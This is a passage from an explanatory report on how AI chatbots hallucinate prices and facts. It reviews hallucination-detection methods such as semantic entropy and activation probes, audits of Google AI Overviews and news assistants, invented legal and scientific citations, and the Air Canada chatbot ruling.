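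Models seem to find simple comparisons easy once the right price is on the page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.5 went over a stated budget in 4% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.0 never did. Comparing several shops is harder. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) uses four simulated shops with 4,421 product offers and fixed prices. When asked to find the cheapest suitable product, GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right set of offers 63% of the time at best, and the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 Plus 54%.

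GPT-5.4 completed 63% of these tasks when it had a place to store notes. Without one, it completed 54%, or 37% when it saw screenshots instead of the page's text and structure. Most of the difficulty may be in finding the offers, since GPT-5.4 completed at most 69% of the tasks that asked for specific products without any price comparison.

| Error | Effect of live retrieval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
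| The model never learned the price | Should fix it if the model finds the right page and copies the figure | No direct test of prices, but Tou and colleagues found a large gain for products |
| The price changed after training | Should fix it if the page is current | Which? found outdated tax rates even in a search-based service |
| The stated price is not in the sources | Can remain | *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* found this with search switched on |
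| The price is for another country | Can remain | Which? found American answers to questions from the UK |
| The answer confuses similar products or years | Can remain | Consumer Reports found this for cars |
| The model misses a cheaper offer | Can remain | Peeters and colleagues found this with fixed prices |

### The missing test of vaccine prices

A direct test would ask open-ended questions about vaccine prices and check the answers against dated CDC price lists, using a protocol like the one in the worked example. Each model would answer the same questions from memory, with web search, and with the correct price list supplied. If a model was wrong from memory but right with search, retrieval fixed the error. If it was wrong with search but right with the list, it failed to find or choose the right page. If it was still wrong with the list, it misread or ignored the list.

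Asking each question in both a vague and an exact form would also show how much of the error rate comes from vague wording.

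## Detecting hallucinations from the model's own signals

Someone who asks a chatbot for a price may have no price list to check the answer against, and checking every claim against outside sources is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of hallucination in the model itself. Some detectors use statements of confidence in the model's output. Others measure how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. A third group uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. None of these detectors needs reference answers to run, but researchers need them to measure how well the detectors work.

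The methods also differ in the access they require. Anyone can ask a commercial chatbot for its confidence or repeat a question, but only the developer can read its activations unless the model's weights are public.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest method is to ask the model for a confidence score along with its answer. Kim and colleagues asked for scores between 0% and 100% on questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Models from several families gave high scores to wrong answers. The scores were near zero when a model also wrote that it did not know, so they added little information beyond the written answer.

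Asking a model directly whether it knows something can also give a misleading answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's small Gemma 2 2B model whether it was sure it knew particular basketball players, films, cities and songs. The model leaned towards "yes" even when it had got every tested fact about them wrong.

The P(True) method shows the model a list of its own sampled answers, followed by its most likely answer, and asks whether that last answer is true or false. The confidence score is the probability the model gives to "true", rather than the word it chooses. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compared P(True) with their own method, which relies on variation between answers.

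### Token probabilities and SelfCheckGPT

The probabilities of the tokens in an answer are another possible signal. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of "Lionel Messi is a", after which a model should put most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", no profession stands out as most likely, so the model spreads the probability over many words, and whichever one it produces is likely to be wrong.

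Commercial services do not always reveal these probabilities. Manakul and colleagues therefore developed SelfCheckGPT, which needs only the generated text. It generates 20 further replies to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original with them. In one version, a language model is asked whether each new reply supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. If only one of the 20 replies supports "Shingrix costs $185 per dose", the score is 0.95, which suggests a hallucination.

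To test the method, the researchers had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. SelfCheckGPT detected false sentences better than token probabilities did. But 73% of the sentences contained errors, so a detector that flagged every sentence would have been right 73% of the time. Using token probabilities raised this figure to 83%, averaged over different cut-offs. Current models make far fewer errors in such passages, which makes detection harder.

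### Semantic entropy step by step

Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about France's capital, but a model divides its probability between them, so the probabilities can suggest uncertainty about the answer when only the wording is uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring uncertainty over meanings.

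1. *Sample.* Put the question to the model ten times with sampling switched on, so that the answers can differ. Also generate one answer at a low temperature, which serves as the model's main answer and is the one to be marked right or wrong.
2. *Group by meaning.* Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. "$185" and "One dose costs $185" belong together. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment.
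3. *Compute the entropy.* Estimate the probability p of each group and add up the groups' contributions:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

The main version of the method calculates p from the token probabilities of the answers in each group. A "discrete" version, which performed about as well, uses the share of answers that fall in each group.

Suppose a model gives these ten answers when asked for the US private-sector price of Shingrix in August 2026.

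| Price given | Number of answers | Share p | −p × ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| $185 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| $215.51 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| $242.67 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| $140 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.280 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.28 nats (using natural logarithms). With ten answers, it can range from 0, when all agree, to 2.30, when all differ. A score of 1.28 is a reason to distrust the answer, but it doesn't show which price is right, and the correct one, $242.67, came up only twice. The score also doesn't depend on how far apart the prices are, so it would be the same if the four groups were only a dollar apart.

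Now suppose that all ten answers are $140. They form one group with p = 1, and because ln 1 is 0, the entropy is zero. But $140 is the 2018 price, so all ten answers are out of date. The method can't detect an error that a model makes every time, and Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that it can. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar warned that the most dangerous failures come when a system is "confident and systematic".

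The entropy can also be high when the answers are correct. In one of the paper's examples, a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the method wrongly predicted a hallucination. The same mistake can happen with prices. If five answers are "$242.67" and five are "about $243", a strict grader will put them in two groups, and the entropy will be 0.69. The entropy is also 0.69 if the question doesn't name the buyer and the model gives the contract price five times and the private-sector price five times, although both prices are correct.

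Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions (trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and mathematics). Their main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

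| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's final activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy therefore ranked about four in five pairs correctly. These figures cover all wrong answers, including the consistent errors that the method is not designed to catch. The models tested date from 2023, and P(True) improved with model size, so it may trail semantic entropy by less in current models.

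For longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. They generated questions that each claim would answer, had GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This worked better than P(True) or simply asking whether the claim was true, but it needs several extra model calls for every claim.

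### Probes that flag invented details

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the current token belongs to a hallucination. This takes almost no extra computation, so the probe can flag a suspicious name or date as the model writes it.

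The difficulty is obtaining labelled examples. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a set of prompts about ten times as large as LongFact. The prompts ask for detailed answers on specialist topics, famous people, research citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date, citation or similar detail in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. Details with too little evidence counted as hallucinated.

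These labels contain many errors, so some of a probe's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels. One person checked 50 labels and agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

The table shows AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B. The stronger probe also has "adapters", small trainable additions to the model's layers. The last column shows the share of hallucinations this probe caught when the researchers set it to flag 10% of the correct items.

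| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters | Caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes were not trained on HealthBench or MATH. They scored as well on HealthBench's medical answers as on LongFact, which suggests that they had learned more than the quirks of one set of prompts. The MATH result is more surprising, because a wrong solution may contain no invented name or date. Transfer from short answers to long ones was weaker. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

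Probes also worked on text from other models, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04. Someone without access to a commercial chatbot's activations could therefore run its answers through an open model and probe that model instead. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) found that a small model's activations sometimes located the start of a larger model's hallucinations slightly better than the larger model's own activations did. But the test contained only 57 such starts, so this is weak evidence.

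Probes don't always beat simpler methods. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, the trained classifier came last, and it did even worse on types of question it had not been trained on. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that confidence measures taken from the output had a higher AUROC than probes in all six models with more than 410 million parameters. The length of the answer may explain part of the disagreement. On short trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Obeso and colleagues found that the entropy of the token probabilities scored slightly higher (0.94) than the simple probe (0.92). On long answers, the probe led by 0.85 to 0.74. Obeso and colleagues also trained on about 25,000 labelled answers, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had 400 training questions per dataset.

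Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to errors in which the details are real but wrongly connected. Many of the price errors in the worked example are of this kind. For instance, "private buyers pay $135.41 for Shingrix" is false even though the vaccine, the buyers and the figure all exist.

A probe can also trigger a correction. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained one probe on Gemma 3 12B to find checkable details and another to judge them. When the second probe flagged a detail, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes scored these responses, and the scores served as rewards for training the model. The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place, 13 from successful retractions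 and corrections, and 35 from inserting them into the answer while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the text more accurate. A developer who used the trained model without the probes would therefore lose most of the benefit.

### Signals of a familiar name

Part of the reason activations contain information about errors seems to be that they encode whether a name is familiar to the model. Ferrando and colleagues looked for this signal in Gemma 2 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

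Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", neither of which exists.

The researchers then changed these features to see whether they affected the model's behaviour. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. Overall, however, strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, and most effects were weaker in larger models. The changes were about twice the size of the model's normal activations, so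 they show what the features can do more clearly than what they do in ordinary use.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, appears to have a similar mechanism. Features that lead it to decline are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. The model can therefore make up an answer when it recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Features for known names were weakly active, and when researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Asked the same question about a lesser-known researcher, it declined without any intervention.

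A model could get a vaccine price wrong in the same way. "Shingrix" appears in many texts, so a model will probably recognise the name even if it never learned the price. If recognising the name is enough to suppress a refusal, the model will give a plausible number. This would also help explain confident errors about well-known products, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation on prices.

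A signal tied to the specific question would be more useful than one tied to the name. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in another small Gemma model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Its AUROC was 0.73, well above chance but too low to rely on by itself.

Detecting an error this way does not supply the missing fact. *Detection Without Correction* reports that shifting activations along the direction a probe had learned corrected none of the wrong answers in any of seven models. This is consistent with the results of Ferrando and colleagues, who changed whether a model answered, not whether it had learned the answer.

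### Fourteen methods compared by type of error

Most tests of detectors treat all wrong answers alike. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods on two fairly small open models and separated the results by their three labels. Semantic illusions are wrong answers that some rewording of the question corrects, confabulations are wrong answers that no rewording corrects, and the third label is expressed uncertainty.

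They assigned one set of labels using only instructions that asked for an answer, and another with an added instruction that allowed "I don't know". The table gives average results for the seven uncertainty-based methods. Its last column shows the share of detected errors that the methods also corrected, under the first set of labels.

| Label | Missed, answer-only labels | Missed, "I don't know" allowed | Corrected |
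|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 34.2% | 50.4% | 3.9% |
| Semantic illusion | 35.6% | 35.9% | 29.5% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 30.8% | 0.0% |

The methods flagged expressed uncertainty most often and gave it the highest average risk scores. Kim and colleagues do not count expressed uncertainty as hallucination, but they conclude that it is mostly what hallucination detectors measure.

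That conclusion seems too strong, because the labels describe questions, while the detectors judged only the answer to the original wording. Allowing "I don't know" moved most confabulations into the expressed-uncertainty group, but the model had still given a wrong answer without hedging to the original question. Users would want a detector to flag that answer. The miss rates fit this reading, since the 50.4% and 30.8% in the middle column, weighted by their shares, average about 33%, close to the 34.2% for confabulations under the answer-only labels.

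The results are better evidence for a narrower point, that detectors often miss the confabulations that persist even when the model is allowed to answer "I don't know". The detectors missed half of these, but this figure is imprecise because only 4% of the wrongly answered questions were in this group and the seven methods' miss rates had a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

The best signal depended on the type of error. Methods based on the model's stated uncertainty were the worst at detecting confabulations. Methods that compared several answers corrected the largest number of semantic illusions, as expected for errors that appear in some answers but not others. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read internal signals detected and corrected the most confabulations. Each group contains only two to four methods, and some methods belong to more than one group.

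Confabulations were also the hardest errors to correct. Only methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected a substantial share, about 20%, and they did better on semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added information often did not include the missing fact. If a model never learned a vaccine's price, an internal signal could at best prompt a search, which would still have to find the right page.

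### Why a high AUROC can still mean many false alarms

A detector gives each answer a score, and its user chooses the threshold above which an answer counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct answers.

- The *recall* is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. The miss rate is the rest.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that it flags.
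- The *precision* is the share of flagged answers that are really wrong.

AUROC combines recall and the false alarm rate over all thresholds. Since it compares wrong answers with right ones in pairs, it doesn't depend on how common errors are. Precision does. If r is the share of answers that are wrong, s the recall and f the false alarm rate,

precision = s × r ÷ (s × r + f × (1 − r))

Suppose an operator checks 1,000 price answers with a detector that has a recall of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, roughly what Obeso and colleagues' best probes achieved on long answers.

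| Wrong answers | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 210 | 70 | 75% |
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 20 | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in every row. But when only 2% of answers are wrong, seven out of eight flags are false alarms. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.4%.

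Gupta and Buscaldi trained probes to find the first token of each hallucination in answers from SmolLM2, a small open model. Only 265 of the 10,985 tokens in the test (2.4%) began a hallucination. One probe had an AUROC of 0.90, but at the threshold used, its recall was 39% and its precision 32%. It found about 103 of the 265 starts and raised about 220 false alarms, though it wrongly flagged only about 2% of the other tokens. Some of those false alarms may have fallen on later tokens of a hallucination.

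For this reason, Gupta and Buscaldi prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across different levels of recall. The probe scored 0.33. A perfect score is 1 and the score expected from random guessing is 0.024, so the signal is real even though most flags were wrong. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that probes score lower when they locate individual tokens than when they judge a whole response, so scores from the two tasks are not comparable.

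Kim and colleagues' detection measures have the opposite gap, because they include misses but not false alarms on correct answers. A detector that flagged every answer would therefore have a miss rate of zero.

The effect of false alarms depends on what the system does with flagged answers. Obeso and colleagues replaced them with abstentions on SimpleQA. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Abstaining made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider that loss too large for practical use.

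Looking up flagged answers is less wasteful. In the last row of the table, an operator who checked every flagged price against the CDC's list would make 112 checks instead of 1,000 and correct 14 of the 20 errors. The other six would still reach users, and they could easily include an old price that the model repeats with full confidence.

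## Audits and incidents in deployed systems

The errors that reach users depend on the model and on the rest of the product, including its search engine, hidden instructions and links. Evidence about products comes from audits, registers and single incidents. In an audit, auditors put a fixed set of questions to a real product and measure its error rate on those questions. A register, such as a list of court cases with invented citations, grows as people discover cases. It gives a minimum count but no rate, because nobody knows how many chatbot-assisted filings were sound or how many false citations went unnoticed. A single incident shows that an error happens in ordinary use and what harm it did, but not how common the error is.

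### Google's AI Overviews

The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to check the summaries that Google's AI writes above search results. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the newspaper's report, 85% of the answers were accurate in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and 91% were accurate in February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3.

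The questions were the 4,326 in SimpleQA. Oumi describes the procedure as follows.

1. A program entered each question into Google's ordinary search page and saved the Overview and its links. If no Overview appeared, the program tried again several times.
2. It then collected the passages that the links pointed to.
3. A model grader compared the Overview with the reference answer. Oumi's account names the grader as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another.
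4. Oumi's own detector, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim in the Overview.

Only 39% of the Gemini 3 Overviews were both correct and fully supported, and the cited passages supported 67% of all claims. Accuracy had improved, but links had become less useful for checking answers, as the share of correct answers with at least some unsupported content rose from 37% to 56%. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that about 54% of the earlier Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

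One Overview wrongly said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The museum opened in May 1986. The Overview linked to three pages: a Facebook post that gave no opening date, a travel blog that was inexact about the date, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Another Overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the hall's website, which lists him.

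The support figures are easy to misread because an Overview failed if even one claim lacked support, including an aside unrelated to the question. Oumi also compared the claims only with the linked passages, not with the whole pages. The newspaper wrote that the linked websites did not completely support the answers, but the missing evidence might sometimes have been elsewhere on the page. Oumi acknowledges that Google's system may have used other parts of the page, or sources it didn't list.

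The 91% also excludes Overviews that Oumi couldn't assess because their links didn't lead to a passage it could locate. Those Overviews may have differed from the rest.

A Google spokesperson rejected the analysis, telling Ortiz that it used one AI to grade another, relied on an old test full of errors, and didn't reflect what people search for (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026).

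The objection that the test contains errors has some merit. SimpleQA's makers estimated that about 3% of its questions were faulty. If the grader marked the Overviews wrong on all of those, the faults would account for a third of the 9% error rate. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version are within about 3 percentage points of each other, but a 3-point difference would also be a third of the measured error rate.

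Oumi defends its use of an AI grader by saying that people checked a sample of the verdicts by hand. For 25 accurate Overviews, it reports no false positives from its detector and about 3% false negatives. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate error rate, and these figures are for the detector, so they don't measure how well the other grader judged correctness.

Google is also right that SimpleQA is not a sample of real searches, but it is unclear which way this biases the result. OpenAI chose hard questions, but they suit a search engine because each has one fixed answer that a web page supports. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point was "somewhat valid" but that outside evaluations were crucial. He added that testing through the ordinary search page is the only option, because researchers seldom get more controlled access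 to such products.

The most quoted number, tens of millions of wrong answers from Google every hour, is also the least reliable. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and applying the 9% error rate on SimpleQA questions gives about 51 million wrong answers an hour. This assumes that every search produces an Overview, which Ortiz points out is not the case, and that ordinary searches go wrong as often as SimpleQA questions. If one search in five produced an Overview and 2% of those were wrong, the total would still be about 2.3 million an hour. The audit can't show which total is closer to the truth.

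### News questions put to four assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the largest audit of AI answers about news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put the same 30 questions, drawn from questions people had really asked, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists from the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

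The audit found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Many news reports led with this figure, but it is not a hallucination rate, because an answer can fail on sourcing even if every statement in it is true. Sourcing problems were the most common kind. They include giving no source, citing one that doesn't support the claim, and making claims about sources that a reader can't verify.

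| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini looks about twice as bad as the other three assistants, almost entirely because of its sourcing. All four had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, ranging from 18% to 22% of answers, or 20% overall.

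Even the 20% figure combines invented content with other errors, and outdated information was one of the most common. When asked in late May 2025 who the Pope was, three assistants named Francis, who had died in April. One of them, Copilot, gave the date of his death in the same answer. Copilot also told a BBC tester that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Quoting the 2018 price of Shingrix as current is the same kind of mistake. Other answers distorted a current source. For example, Gemini claimed that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned their sale and supply.

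Invention is easiest to check in direct quotations, because they can be compared with the source word for word. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a quotation, 12% had significant problems with it, which is about 126 answers, or just under 5% of all those rated. These problems include altered and misattributed quotations as well as invented ones, so less than 5% of all answers had a significant problem caused by an invented quotation. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave quotations from a trade union and the city council that the journalists could not find anywhere. It also reworded a real quotation from the union's leader. The study doesn't report how often the assistants invented facts outside quotation marks.

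The choice of questions strongly affected the error rate. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A set with more questions like the second would have produced a much lower overall rate. The prompts also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which most users don't do. This may have caused some of the sourcing problems, since an assistant might cite a page from that broadcaster that didn't fit the question.

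The raters were professionals, but they were judging how products treated their own employers' work, and the report calls for publishers to have more control over that work. This is a reason to give more weight to checkable errors, such as naming the wrong Pope, than to judgements about tone or context, though it doesn't make the ratings wrong.

The study followed up an earlier BBC study. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that fall is too large to be due to chance, but the fall in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be. The two rounds also used different versions of some products, including paid versions in the first round and free ones in the second, so the comparison doesn't isolate improvements in the models.

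The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) seems not to have published new test results since October 2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the union was still using those figures in July 2026, after developers had replaced the models it tested.

Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, describes a newer, narrower audit by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The testers based their questions on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This difference is a reason not to apply the error rate of AI Overviews to chatbots, or the reverse, even when the same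 company makes both.

### A government chatbot tested on health questions

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions about federal services and information. The next day the physician Céline Gounder, a medical correspondent for CBS News, published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026). She asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and it got some right and some wrong.

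Even if the doctor had drawn her 37 questions at random from what the public asks, the resulting rate would have a margin of error of up to 16 percentage points. She picked questions on disputed subjects instead, which is a sensible way to find dangerous answers but a poor way to estimate how often people receive them.

The test's results may also depend on the choice of reference answer. America.gov promises "simple answers only from official government sources", and its health answers cite agencies under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines. In November 2025 one of those agencies, the CDC, rewrote its web page on autism to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. Large studies have found no link. A chatbot that repeated the rewritten page would be faithful to its source but would mislead the reader about the evidence.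 A grader would mark its answer correct against official pages but wrong against the medical literature. The problem is smaller for vaccine prices, since the CDC's list is itself the record of what public programmes pay.

The chatbot also changed soon after its launch. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it at first contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election, and then stopped answering certain political questions. The health answers may not have changed in the same way, but an audit of any online product covers only the days on which testers used it. Repeating the same questions at intervals would show whether the answers improved.

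### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known register of hallucinations. His online database lists court and tribunal decisions from around the world in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on false material from generative AI. Most entries involve cases that don't exist, but he also records invented quotations and real cases that don't support the point they're cited for. The count passed 700 in December 2025. By then he was adding several cases a day, whereas earlier he had added only a few each month.

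A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if it gets past the person filing it, an opponent or judge notices it, and it appears in a written decision that Charlotin learns of. The database therefore misses citations that the author removed before filing, that nobody checked, or that a judge ignored. An entry may cover one false citation or dozens.

The steep rise has several possible explanations. More lawyers and self-represented litigants now use chatbots, judges have learned to look for false citations, and publicity leads more people to report them. The register could therefore grow faster even if models were inventing fewer cases per question. HalluHard's legal questions are better evidence of how often models invent cases, because the researchers know how many claims they checked.

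The register does show the consequences of hallucination well. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated, and fined him $10,000. He had used ChatGPT to improve his writing and had not read the result before filing it. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim for damages in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. In both cases, a search of a legal database would have exposed the problem in minutes.

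### Invented references in science and public health

A checker can calculate the rate of false references in scientific papers by scanning every paper in a known collection. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, reported on 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It had confirmed about 100 invented references in 51 of them (1.1%). If the average paper cites 40 works, the confirmed inventions make up about 0.05% of all references.

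In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe similarly checked papers from three series of language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. They found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference, mostly from 2025. Because the publication dates are known, the increase is not simply due to people looking harder in the later year.

These are still minimum figures for bad citations, because scans of this kind check only for references that match no publication. They miss citations of real papers that don't support the sentence citing them, which were far more common on HalluHard's research questions. A false reference shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up, but it doesn't prove that the paper's results are wrong, as the NeurIPS organisers pointed out in reply to GPTZero.

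A nonexistent reference does not prove that anyone used AI. In June 2025 the CDC posted slides for a meeting of its vaccine advisers on thimerosal, a preservative in a small share of flu vaccines. The presenter was Lyn Redwood, a former leader of an anti-vaccine group. One slide cited a 2008 study of the preservative's long-term effects on the brain and listed Robert Berman of the University of California, Davis, as an author. Berman told Reuters that he had not carried out or published such a study. He had co-written a paper with a similar title in a different journal, but its findings did not match the slide's claim. The CDC then replaced the slides with a version that omitted the study.

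Nobody has shown that AI produced that reference. A chatbot could well have merged a real title with false details, but so could a person working from memory or copying a faulty list. There was stronger evidence of AI use a month earlier, when journalists found nonexistent studies cited in the government's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. Some web addresses in its references contained a tag associated with OpenAI's tools. This suggests that someone used such a tool while compiling the references, though it doesn't establish which errors came from it. The slides had no such trace, so their reference can be counted as false but not as an AI hallucination.

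### Invented pizza specials and a planted championship

The closest real case to an invented vaccine discount involved a pizzeria. In August 2025, Stefanina's in Wentzville, Missouri, asked customers on Facebook not to use Google's AI to look up its specials. Eva Gannon, whose family runs the restaurant, told the local television station First Alert 4 that customers had become angry with staff over offers that did not exist, such as a large pizza for the price of a small one. She said a small business could not honour deals that Google's AI had made up.

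Outsiders can't tell from her account how the false offers arose. The system may have invented them, or taken an old special or another restaurant's offer from a web page, but the difference mattered little to the staff. The case shows that a false price can harm a business that didn't state it or choose the product that did, and that the business may learn of it only when customers complain. A clinic that charges $237 for Shingrix could face the same argument with a patient who had read "$185" at the top of a search page.

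Some false answers have a traceable source. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, wrote a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota that never took place and ranked himself first. A day later, according to The Star, Google listed him first among technology journalists known for competitive eating and cited his win. As with bixonimania, a planted page was enough to produce a false answer. Google replied that most examples of such manipulation involve searches that people wouldn't really make. That is a fair reply about hot-dog contests but less so about prices, because buyers often search for them and sellers have a reason to publish misleading pages.

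### Air Canada's refund rule

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a false statement by a company's chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date of issue, but the airline did not give that discount after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused the discount.

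He took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which in outline requires five things:

- the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care;
- it made an untrue or misleading statement;
- it was negligent in doing so;
- the claimant reasonably relied on the statement;
- the reliance caused a loss.

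Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that a chatbot is just part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on the site.

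The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal answered that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

The well-known Air Canada ruling doesn't show that a language model invented the rule. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place in the month ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may have been an older system with scripted replies. The tribunal's legal reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, but its decisions don't bind other courts.

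The same reasoning would apply to a pharmacy whose chatbot quoted $185 for Shingrix when the pharmacy charged $242.67. But the customer would normally see the real price before paying and could walk away, so the loss might be only a wasted trip. Moffatt, by contrast, learned the true rule only after he had bought the tickets and flown.

### Rulings against AI developers in 2025 and 2026

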